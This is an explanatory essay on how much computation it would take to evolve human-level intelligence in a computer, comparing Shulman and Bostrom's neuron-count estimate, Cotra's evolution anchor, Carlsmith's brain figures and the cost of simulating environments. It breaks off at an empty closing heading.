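# What it would cost to evolve human-level intelligence in a computer, and who could pay

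## What does it mean to evolve intelligence in a computer, and why estimate the price?

Human intelligence evolved by natural selection over hundreds of millions of years, as animals with slightly different nervous systems competed and reproduced. One conceivable way to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is to copy that process. Programmers would simulate many agents on a computer, let the more capable ones reproduce with random changes, and continue until intelligence appeared. They would not need to understand intelligence beforehand, but they would need a great deal of computation, because the computer has to run every agent that fails as well as the few that succeed. Published estimates of the amount differ by many factors of ten, and the amount determines whether a university, a large company or nobody could carry out the project.

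### How an evolutionary algorithm works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidate designs, tests them, and copies the better ones with random changes. Eiben and Smith's textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* explains its parts with a toy problem, finding the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square. Each candidate has a genome, here a string of five binary digits, so 10010 stands for 18. The fitness function is the test that determines which candidates reproduce. Here it squares the number, so 10010 scores 324.

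A run might start with four random genomes, 10010, 01101, 01000 and 00101, which stand for 18, 13, 8 and 5. Their scores are 324, 169, 64 and 25. Selection removes the two lowest. The two survivors pass into the next generation, along with a copy of each in which mutation flips one random digit. In the copy of 10010, the third digit flips and gives 10110, or 22, which scores 484. In the copy of 01101, the second digit flips and gives 00101, or 5, which scores lower than its parent. The average score still rises from 145.5 to 250.5. Another round could turn 10110 into 11110, or 30, which is one flip away from the best possible genome. Many versions of the method also recombine two parents. For example, joining the first digit of 10010 to the last four of 01101 makes 11101, or 29. The program does all this without any information about why a leading 1 makes a number large.

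Evolving a mind would require a genome that describes a brain, for instance the connections of an artificial neural network or a set of rules for growing one. The test would be a period of life in a simulated world. The test would not need an explicit score, because agents that find food and avoid danger can leave more offspring.

The cost follows from the structure of the loop. In *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution by Risi, Tang, Ha and colleagues (2025), the sample program calls the test once for each member of the population in each generation. Hence:

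total computation = population size × number of generations × computation per test

Three generations of the toy problem take 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 multiplications. The formula leaves out the work of selecting and mutating, which is usually small. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, note that the fitness function typically takes the most computation, and that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and thought. In an invented example, a simulated brain needs a billion operations per simulated second and each test lasts 100 simulated seconds, so one test takes 10^11 operations. Testing a thousand such agents in each of ten thousand generations takes 10^18 operations. Spreading the tests over many machines shortens the wait but doesn't change the total.

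Engineers can choose the population size and design the test, but not how many generations will be enough, because mutation and selection involve chance. Eiben and Smith warn that there is mostly no guarantee of reaching the best solution, so programmers commonly add a stopping rule, such as a cap on the number of tests. Engineers can therefore easily work out what a planned run will cost, but it is hard to say how much they would have to spend to succeed. For small problems, they can find out by trying. Human-level intelligence is only known to have evolved in nature, so estimates of the price start from biology.

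### Units

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Authors often write "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either the amount or the speed, and the reader has to work out which they mean from the context.

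The Japanese K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom describe as the most powerful in the world when they wrote, provided about 10^16 FLOP/s. In ten million seconds, a little under four months, it could perform a total of about 10^23 FLOP. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took roughly that much, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^23 and 10^26 are three orders of magnitude apart. Multiplying a rate by a duration also gives a total for past evolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, multiplied a rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all animal nervous systems together by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41 FLOP; Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, reproduces the derivation. A computer doing the same amount of computation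 in one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, would need to run at about 3 × 10^33 FLOP/s. The literature on evolution contains both rates and totals, which can be compared only when the running time is known.

### Where the question came from

The argument that evolution shows AI to be feasible goes back at least to *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976). Moravec pointed out that intelligent behaviour had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of vertebrates, octopuses and squid had only a primitive net of nerves, yet octopuses and squid developed large brains and imaging eyes independently of vertebrates. He took this as a sign that intelligence need not be so difficult to construct, and compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before engineers achieved it. He thought AI lacked computing power. He estimated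 that existing machines were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system and thought that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, restated the case more cautiously. He expected success to take about as long as other technological achievements, rather than to come "in short order", as promised in the first version. He also added, as a general principle, that if something has evolved naturally, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult.

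Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled his 1974 plan to connect a million single-chip computers and so reach a trillion operations per second, then his rough figure for the brain. He expected this to take about ten years and a few billion dollars, and the growing machine was to be "a platform to evolve the algorithms". But his estimate covers only hardware fast enough to run one brain. It doesn't include the computing needed for an evolutionary search, which has to run a great many candidate brains, one after another or side by side.

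His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, held that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply kept among McCarthy's computer files, likewise argues that even a billion times more processing power might not produce human-level intelligence from the ideas then current. Evolutionary search is interesting partly because, given enough computation, the search itself might supply the missing ideas. Whether that is a practical proposal or a thought experiment depends on how much computation it would need.

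The philosopher David Chalmers later formalized the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do so, people can probably do so too "before long", by which he means within centuries. Evolution works without foresight, so intelligent designers ought to be faster. He notes that someone could resist this conclusion by holding that evolution had supernatural help, needed enormous luck, or needed a history too complex to duplicate artificially. To meet such doubts, he specifies that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That wording excludes miracles and, as he intends it, extraordinary luck, but not a history that is too expensive to repeat. Chalmers had less need to settle the matter because artificial evolution was only one of several routes he considered, alongside emulating a brain, programming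 an AI directly and machine learning.

Shulman and Bostrom saw that two different arguments were in play and separated them. By human-level AI they mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Their "argument from problem difficulty" has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
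3. What is not hard for evolution, in this sense, is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level intelligence before long, by whatever method they find. The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" has the same first two premises, but in place of the others is the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors underwent. Its conclusion is that evolutionary algorithms will then produce results comparable to nature's, including human-level intelligence.

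Both arguments rest on the second premise, in which "not hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, so most planets with life would evolve human-level intelligence. Alternatively, Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky. Our existence is poor evidence against this, because observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are.

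Beyond that shared premise, the two arguments need different support. In the argument from problem difficulty, the third premise is a judgement about human ingenuity. The resulting AI would have to run on practicable hardware, but the argument does not depend on how much computation a search would take, so no figure in FLOP could confirm or refute it. Shulman and Bostrom object that optimism about engineers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. They add that anyone optimistic enough about engineers does not need evolution as a premise, because engineers that clever could also solve problems that defeat blind selection.

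The argument from evolutionary algorithms needs a price estimate because its hardware premise holds only if people will be able to buy as much computation as the search would take. If the premise fails, engineers might still reach human-level AI by a cheaper method, so a prohibitive price for evolution is weak evidence that AI is far away. A low price would be much more informative, because it would mean that a known process could produce intelligence without any further insight.

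### Three different amounts of computation

A figure for "the computation of evolution" may refer to how much computation happened in nature, how much a computer would need to rerun evolution faithfully, or the least that a successful search would need. These amounts can differ by many orders of magnitude.

The amount of computation evolution used in nature depends on what counts as computing. Cotra counted only nervous systems, from the first neurons onward. The essay *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that DNA is what evolves, and that an animal's neural activity affects the future of its DNA only through survival and reproduction. The heart, the gut and the surroundings affect it in the same way, so on this view they should be counted too.

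A faithful rerun of evolution would have to calculate both how each simulated brain responds and what it is responding to, neither of which nature had to calculate. Sempere compares this to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, for which the computer has to keep track of the board as well as run the model that chooses the moves. For animals, the equivalent of the board is a body and a habitat, and the cost of simulating them is the environment cost. It could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how realistic the simulated world has to be.

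Anyone paying for the work would care most about the cheapest search that succeeds. Engineers could skip much of natural history. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, a computer runs on electricity, so nobody has to re-evolve the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, and the fitness function can reward intelligence directly. A faithful rerun of evolution that worked would be one successful search, so the cheapest search cannot cost more than that. The savings are very uncertain, and Shulman and Bostrom allow that they might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

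Much of the debate about Cotra's figure switches between these amounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, summarises her "evolution anchor" as equating the computation needed to train transformative AI (AI defined by its impact on the world) with the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Her stated reason is that human-designed algorithms should be about as efficient as natural selection. The anchor is therefore a guess, based on evolution's total computation, about how much computation modern methods would need to make an AI, and it does not require simulating any organisms. Sempere finds the anchor persuasive for another reason. He expects that people who "literally reran evolution", or who used as much computation as evolution did, would have a high chance of producing human-like intelligence. Those two options require different amounts of computation, because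 only the literal rerun includes a simulated natural world. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's post, remarked that it was unclear whether Cotra's report was about simulating all of evolution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post read the anchor as something closer to an AI playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

Which criticisms matter depends on how the estimate is read. Simulating oceans and an atmosphere would increase the computation needed for a faithful rerun of evolution, perhaps by a great deal, but that is no objection to the guess that human algorithms are about as efficient as natural selection. The total computation evolution used is a safe upper limit for the most efficient search only if the simulated world can be simple and evolution did not produce intelligence by a fluke.

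## How much computation did the brains of evolving animals perform?

Animal brains don't perform floating-point operations. A neuron receives electrical and chemical signals from other cells, and when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, it sends a signal onward. To express this activity in FLOP, someone has to decide how much arithmetic a computer would need to stand in for a neuron. The rest is multiplication:

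total computation = neurons alive at any one time × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds of evolution

Shulman and Bostrom use this method, and so does Cotra, although Cotra works with whole animals instead of neurons. The two estimates cover different animals and assign very different amounts of computation to a neuron. Depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are, the two totals either nearly agree or differ by ten orders of magnitude.

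### From insects to 10^25 neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation an evolutionary search would need by counting neurons. They think the number of organisms is a poor guide, because most of the computation goes into testing the candidates. Some 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (single-celled organisms such as bacteria) are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. The neuron count starts with insects, which make up much of the animal life on land. Ants alone account for an estimated 15 to 20 percent of land animals' total mass.

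Insect brains vary a great deal in size. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To be on the high side, the authors gave every insect the brain of a fruit fly:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

They then multiplied by ten to cover everything else with a nervous system, including birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods, which are tiny crustaceans, for a total of 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, each with fewer than 10^11 neurons, so together they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

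For the duration, they took a billion years, which they describe as longer than nervous systems have existed. They also wanted the computer to finish in one year, so it would have to run a billion times faster than life. The speed it needs is therefore:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOP/s per neuron = 10^34 × FLOP/s per neuron

The estimate now depends on the last factor, the computing power needed to simulate each neuron, which comes from earlier work by Sandberg and Bostrom on emulating brains. An extremely simple model, in which a neuron does little more than add up its inputs and fire when the sum is large enough, takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which calculates the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartment model, which divides the cell into many segments so that different branches can respond separately, takes 1,000 to 10,000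 times more than that. A model that describes groups of neurons together could need 100 to 1,000 times less computing power per neuron than the simple one.

Putting each of these costs into the formula gives the following figures, rounded to the nearest order of magnitude before the conversion to a total:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed to finish in a year (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
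|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

### An error at the low end

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which over a year (about 3 × 10^7 seconds) comes to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The top of the range follows from their inputs, but the bottom is too low by a factor of a thousand, unless they left out a step. Their least demanding neuron model uses 1 FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s. To reach 10^31, each neuron would have to use a thousandth of that, or one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes, and they describe no model that uses so little.

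Correcting the lower figure to 10^34 FLOP/s strengthens their conclusion that even a century of growth in computing power would not close the gap. They estimated that ordinary computers had been taking 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. At that rate, a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would take the K computer from 10^16 to roughly 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the printed lower figure. Reaching the corrected figure would take another three orders of magnitude, or 20 more years.

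Bostrom used the estimate again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and readers have reported it in different forms. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* by KatjaGrace (2014), gave Bostrom's range as 10^30 to 10^40 "FLOPSyears". One FLOPSyear is the computation done in a year at 1 FLOP/s, so the range is 3 × 10^37 to 3 × 10^47 FLOP. The upper figure is four orders of magnitude below the one in the 2012 paper and corresponds to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons.

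An explainer in PsyPost starts from Bostrom's 10^25 neurons and billion years, assumes up to about 10^6 calculations per second for each neuron, and arrives at a computer performing 10^39 calculations per second. The exact product is 10^40. The explainer loses a factor of ten by rounding down twice by a factor of three, first for the calculations a neuron makes in a year and then for the final speed. That error is harmless here. More importantly, a figure of 10^39 or 10^40 attributed to Bostrom assumes one fairly detailed neuron model and is not his best guess.

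### From worms to 10^41 FLOP

Cotra's calculation, the evolution anchor, is shorter. She counted nematodes, a phylum of small worms. She took their number from a blog post's estimates of how many animals of each kind are alive, which put it between 10^20 and 10^22. She used 10^21 and assumed that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s

Over the time since the first neurons, which is rounded down to 10^16 seconds, this rate gives Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP. Cotra looked up the date of the split between animals and their nearest relatives and found about 600 million years ago, which is 2 × 10^16 seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, restate the input as a billion years, or 10^16 seconds, but a billion years is 3 × 10^16 seconds. Using 600 million or a billion years would double or triple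 the total, a small change in an estimate this rough.

Cotra chose nematodes after comparing them with people. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about as much as all nematodes combined. But for most of the past there were far fewer people or none, while tiny animals were probably about as common as they are now. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that there were at most 10^7 people before agriculture, humans then performed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total. Cotra concluded that the "average ancestor" over the whole period was a tiny creature with very little computing power.

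The word "ancestor" is misleading here. The 10^21 animals are all the nematodes alive, and hardly any of the animals in such a count would have had human descendants. Epoch AI illustrates the anchor with a tree of life in which every branch with neurons counts towards the total, and describes evolution as a very large search that eventually found the human brain. On that view, it makes sense to include the other branches, because nobody could have said beforehand which would lead to high intelligence. The other animals were also the predators, prey and competitors that made a better brain useful.

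Counting only our own line of descent would produce a much lower figure. If, for illustration, the ancestral species at any time had 10^12 members, each with the brain of a nematode, the total would be 10^12 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^32 FLOP, nine orders of magnitude below the anchor. That would be the right estimate only for someone who already knew which lineage to follow and didn't need to simulate any other animals.

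### Why the two estimates differ

Converting Cotra's nematodes into neurons makes the estimates directly comparable. The best-studied nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has 302 neurons. If that is typical, 10^21 nematodes have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, and 10^4 FLOP/s per animal is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The table compares these figures with Shulman and Bostrom's calculation using their simple neuron model.

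| | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at one time | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 |
| FLOP/s for all animals | 10^28 | 10^25 |
| Seconds of evolution | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 |

The totals differ by a factor of about 3,000. The number of neurons and the computation assumed for each contribute a factor of 30 apiece, and rounding the time contributes another factor of three. At the lowest assumption of 1 FLOP/s per neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's total falls to 3 × 10^41, which is close to Cotra's. The evolution anchor therefore lies just below the bottom of the corrected range, though it falls well inside the printed range, which begins at 3 × 10^38.

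The near agreement at the bottom is partly a coincidence, since Cotra assumes fewer neurons but more computation for each. The neuron counts are still reassuringly close, given that one estimate starts from insects and the other from worms. The population data behind them are thin. Shulman and Bostrom's figure for insects comes from a 1952 publication, and the range for nematodes covers a factor of a hundred. Yet it is hard to change the total number of neurons very much. If the average insect had 3,000 neurons instead of 100,000, all insects together would have only 3 × 10^22, but nematodes would still have ten times as many. Adding Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons to Cotra's calculation, at her 33 FLOP/s per neuron, raises her total from 10^41 to about 4 × 10^41.

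Both estimates also assume that animal populations were always as large as they are today. If animals were scarce for the first half of the period, the totals would be too high by about a factor of two. Only a much longer period of scarcity would change the order of magnitude.

The estimated computation per neuron varies by ten orders of magnitude between Shulman and Bostrom's least and most demanding models. This variation accounts for the entire width of their corrected range, because they held everything else fixed. Ahuja and Schmidt complain more generally that some parameters in Cotra's framework range over many orders of magnitude, that the bounds are hard to set and sometimes arbitrary, and that turning FLOP into intelligence is "abstract and weird". For the total computation of past brains, their complaint applies mostly to the estimate of computation per neuron.

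### What the human brain suggests about the price of a neuron

Researchers have studied the brain's computation most carefully in humans. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He asked what speed would be enough for a computer to do every task the brain does, given the right software.

He gave most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's parts well enough to reproduce its performance. This includes modeling the signals that cross synapses (the junctions between neurons), whether each neuron fires, and the changes involved in learning. Estimates of this kind run from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a range he found plausible. He saw reasons for both higher and lower estimates, but thought the reasons for lower ones were stronger.

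A second method starts from a part of the nervous system whose function machines can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusted this method less because it is unclear how much computation it would take to fully reproduce those functions, and the retina may not be typical of the brain. He took the results for the visual cortex as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. Some estimates based on recent neural-network models of the retina were higher, but he considered them even weaker evidence. A third method uses the brain's energy supply to set an upper bound, and a fourth, which he discussed only briefly, uses the amount of information that parts of the brain exchange.

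Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is required. He asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative because his training is in philosophy, neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic than most to low estimates.

Divided by the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons, Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, with a central figure of 10,000. That casts doubt on both ends of Shulman and Bostrom's range. Their highest estimate, 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, implies 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain, the level that Carlsmith thinks is unlikely to be necessary. Their lowest, 1 FLOP/s per neuron, implies 10^11 FLOP/s, a hundred times below the bottom of his range.

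Applying Carlsmith's range of FLOP/s per neuron to 10^25 neurons over a billion years gives between 3 × 10^43 and 3 × 10^47 FLOP. This probably overestimates the computation in small animals' brains. Human neurons have many synapses each, as Shulman and Bostrom mention, and the mechanistic method counts computation for every signal through a synapse. A worm's neuron has far fewer inputs, so Cotra can consistently use 33 FLOP/s for a nematode's neuron and a figure for people that works out at 10,000 per neuron. Accepting Carlsmith's range and allowing generously for simpler neurons would give a total somewhere between Cotra's 10^41 and about 10^47 FLOP. That range still spans a factor of a million, but it excludes the upper four orders of magnitude of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

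Leaving them out assumes that a simulated neuron only has to do what a real neuron does. That assumption suits Carlsmith's question but may not suit a rerun of evolution, because natural selection could alter anything about a neuron, including the shape of its branches and the channels in its membrane. If some of the improvements that led to human intelligence were changes of that kind, a simple model could not represent them, and the search might need Hodgkin-Huxley or multicompartment neurons. But a simulated population could find different improvements that work with simpler parts. The estimates give the computation each level of detail would require, but they don't establish which level the search would need.

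The estimate for the human brain affects the anchor mainly because it is the best evidence about how much computation neurons need in general. Humans themselves add little to the total. If a human brain needed 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the 10^7 people alive before agriculture would have contributed 10^24 FLOP/s, still only a tenth of what Cotra attributes to nematodes.

Running a brain also requires storing and moving data. Carlsmith assumed that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. That is a large assumption for 10^25 neurons. Even with just one number per neuron, the computer would have to store 10^25 numbers, and it would need more memory to record which neurons are connected.

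### Counting creatures instead of neurons

Another way to measure the scale of evolution is to count the organisms that have lived. The AI researcher Eric Baum (2004) very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report in a note. If bacteria count as creatures, the lower end is certainly too low, because more prokaryotes than that are alive today.

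Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have found its designs by brute force, trying possible genomes until one worked. DNA is written in four chemical letters, so a sequence of 67 letters has 4^67 possible forms, which is more than 10^40. Even at the top of Baum's range, too few creatures have lived to try every version of a sequence that short, and the genomes of animals run to many millions of letters. Evolution must therefore have tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, building on designs that already worked. Shulman and Bostrom add that Baum considered only one planet. If life arose on a great many, the number of trials behind the first human-level intelligence could be much larger.

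Baum's figure of 10^40 is a count of creatures, each treated as one test, while Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is the total computation their nervous systems performed, so the two numbers are close only by accident. A bacterium adds one to Baum's count and nothing to Cotra's total. A nematode that lives for a month at 10^4 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^10 FLOP, and a person who lives for thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24. Each adds one to Baum's count, although simulating the person's life would take some forty trillion times as much computation.

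Animals' lifespans also affect the two measures differently. Suppose 10^19 insects are alive at any time and each lives for a year. Over a billion years, that makes 10^28 insects, and with 10^5 simple neurons each, simulating one insect's life takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP. If each lived for a month instead, there would be twelve times as many insects, but each would take a twelfth as much computation. The neural total would be 3 × 10^43 FLOP in both cases, so neither Shulman and Bostrom nor Cotra needed to know generation times.

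However, an engineer planning a search can't tell from total neural activity how many candidates evolution needed, or whether shorter lives would have been long enough to evaluate them. The engineer would need to know both, but only for the animals whose evolution had some bearing on intelligence.

Counting computation only from the first neurons onward assumes that the important discoveries lie in the structure of nervous systems. Shulman and Bostrom attribute that view to the AI researcher Shane Legg, who used it to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress with much less computation than nature had. Baum disagreed. He held that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons, because the way genomes are organised is itself a useful representation for an evolutionary search. If he is right, these estimates omit part of what has to be rediscovered, and the computation for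 that part would have to be estimated from something other than neural activity.

The totals also leave out the growth of the brain, because Shulman and Bostrom's FLOP/s per neuron cover only a cell that is already in place. In KatjaGrace's reading group, a commenter called leplen pointed out that individual neurons don't divide a brain into two hemispheres, so something else must describe how they are organised, and that would need computation of its own. The amount could be negligible if the genome simply lists the connections of a network, but it could be considerable if the program had to simulate cells dividing and growing towards one another. Both estimates also leave out the bodies and surroundings in which the brains would have to live.

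## Would simulating the world cost more than simulating the brains?

Neuron counts leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. Evolution had a realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom remark, but a computer would have to work out how a grain of soil moves when a worm pushes against it, and that the worm has no more offspring once a bird swallows it.

A simulated body has to turn the output of neurons into movement, and turn light, pressure and chemicals into input. Real bodies also solve problems without neurons. An immune system learns to recognise new diseases, for example, and a neuron count leaves that out. The counts include the brains of predators and prey, but they leave out the plants, fungi and microbes that feed, shelter and infect animals, because these have no brains.

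Programmers can't avoid this work by recording one stream of sensory signals and playing it to every brain. What an animal senses next depends on what it has just done, so the recording would need a response for every action any animal might take.

Cotra considered how much computation environments would need and decided not to add a separate term for it. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and she thought some abstract mathematical worlds might take little computation to run yet be rich enough to support very intelligent agents. In video games, as she understood it, the agent and the game engine used roughly similar amounts of computation. She thought the AI would probably use most of the computation even in a rich simulated world. Her reasoning fits the anchor when the anchor serves as a guess about modern training methods. It is less reassuring for rerunning evolution,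 because most of the animals in her count have brains far smaller than the AI she had in mind, and simulating their worlds may not take proportionally less computation.

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere quotes Misha Yagudin's scale for judging how much the omission matters. If simulating the environment adds 10 percent to the computation needed for the brains, the error is within the model's precision. If the environment needs as much computation as the brains, the omission is concerning. If it needs ten times as much, the estimate is a mistake, and if it needs 10^10 times as much, the estimate is a disaster.

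### A game and a weather model

Sempere did not know how large or detailed a world would have to be, so he gave two examples. The less demanding one is Minecraft, a video game in which players dig and build in a landscape made of blocks. The processor and graphics card that a website recommends for it can together run at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. The more demanding one is a planet the size of Earth with a complex atmosphere, which he thought might take far more computing power to simulate than existing supercomputers have. For comparison, he mentioned a £1.2 billion weather-forecasting machine that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

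Ahuja and Schmidt turned the examples into totals. For the atmosphere they used a slower computer, the Earth Simulator, with a peak speed of about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. They multiplied each speed by the 10^16 seconds in Cotra's estimate:

Minecraft: 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 5 × 10^27 FLOP

Atmosphere: 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 4 × 10^29 FLOP

Both are negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for the brains, as the larger is four trillionths of that. Even running Sempere's faster weather computer for the whole period would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of the brains' total.

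The atmospheric total is too high because Ahuja and Schmidt calculated it as if the computer had to run for as long as the history it simulates, though they noted that it would not have to. By their figures, the weather program took 1,518 seconds and about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate one day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the program used about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, almost exactly the speed of the Minecraft machine. With this correction, the atmospheric and Minecraft totals are both about 5 × 10^27 FLOP.

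That coincidence is a reason to doubt that these figures measure how rich a world is. A weather model calculates wind, temperature, moisture and the like in large blocks of air, and it contains no soil, leaves or animals. The Minecraft machine shows one player a small part of one landscape. Each figure covers a single copy of a single world, however many agents live in it. The brains in Cotra's estimate belong to 10^21 worms alive at the same time, all of which need bodies and an environment.

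A simulation that needs little total computation can also take a very long time to run. The weather program ran about 57 times faster than real weather, and at that speed it would need more than five million years to simulate 10^16 seconds. Each moment depends on the one before, so programmers can't simulate different centuries at the same time on different computers. They can divide the map among more processors, but neighbouring regions have to keep exchanging results, and the delays eventually limit the speed.

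### Dividing the computation among the animals

A commenter who replied to Sempere asked how good a world could be simulated with the amount of computation allotted to the brains. Cotra's brains use 10^25 FLOP/s. The commenter allowed 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, an addition too small to matter in such a rough estimate. Allowing the environment the full 10^25 FLOP/s would double the total and makes the arithmetic easier.

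Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A ten-by-ten-metre plot would get 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, four times the speed of the Minecraft machine. The commenter thought half of this would probably be enough for very detailed physics.

Sharing the computation among animals gives less consistent results. With 10 billion human-sized creatures, each gets:

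10^25 FLOP/s ÷ 10^10 creatures = 10^15 FLOP/s

That is as much as 2,000 Minecraft machines, and the commenter expected about half of it to produce nearly photorealistic graphics in real time. With 10^21 worms, each gets:

10^25 FLOP/s ÷ 10^21 worms = 10^4 FLOP/s

Suppose the program divides a worm's body into 20 segments and updates them 50 times a second. Each segment then gets ten operations per update to cover its muscles, its contact with the soil and the chemicals around it, which is barely enough for the crudest mechanics. If every worm had its own Minecraft machine, the environment would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP over the whole period. This is fifty million times the evolution anchor and approaches Yagudin's disaster.

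The commenter didn't think the worms mattered much and preferred the calculation for human-sized creatures. But the 10^25 FLOP/s came from the worms, so anyone who leaves them out of the world should also leave them out of the brain count and recalculate the budget for the remaining animals. Comparing each animal's world with its own brain is more consistent. The table does this for a Minecraft machine, using Cotra's figures for nematodes and people, and Shulman and Bostrom's simple neurons for the insects.

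| Animal | Brain (FLOP/s) | Cost of a Minecraft machine compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 50 million times as much |
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 5,000 times as much |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 500 times as much |
| Human | 10^15 | one two-thousandth as much |

Simulating the environment therefore adds little to the computation for animals with large brains, but could add an enormous amount for those with small brains, which were most of the animals for most of the time. The comparison also depends on the neuron model. With Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neurons, at 10^10 FLOP/s each, a fruit fly's brain would take 10^15 FLOP/s, and its environment would take as little computation relative to its brain as a person's does.

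Giving a worm its own Minecraft machine is wasteful, however. The graphics card accounts for more than 90 percent of the machine's speed, and its main job is to draw pictures for a human player. The nematode *C. elegans* has no eyes. Many worms can also share a patch of soil, which the program then has to simulate only once. A better formula would be:

environment cost = shared surroundings + number of animals × cost of one body and its senses

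Sempere's examples apply to the first term, which doesn't have to grow with the population, but the second term does have to. If a worm's body and senses took 10^6 FLOP/s, enough for a thousand operations per segment per update in the example, 10^21 worms would need 10^27 FLOP/s. The environment would then need a hundred times as much computation as the brains, and the total would rise from 10^41 to about 10^43 FLOP. The figure of 10^6 is only an illustration, but it doesn't take much physics to exceed the 10^4 operations a second that the brain performs.

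Programmers could reduce the computation required. The commenter suggested simulating a smaller planet with more habitable land, and doing most of the computation where the creatures are. Another participant objected that things cross from one region into the next, that the world has to stay consistent, and that saving computation might require more memory. For example, if the program doesn't simulate an empty valley for a thousand years, it still has to calculate what has grown there when an animal walks in.

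### Counting atoms

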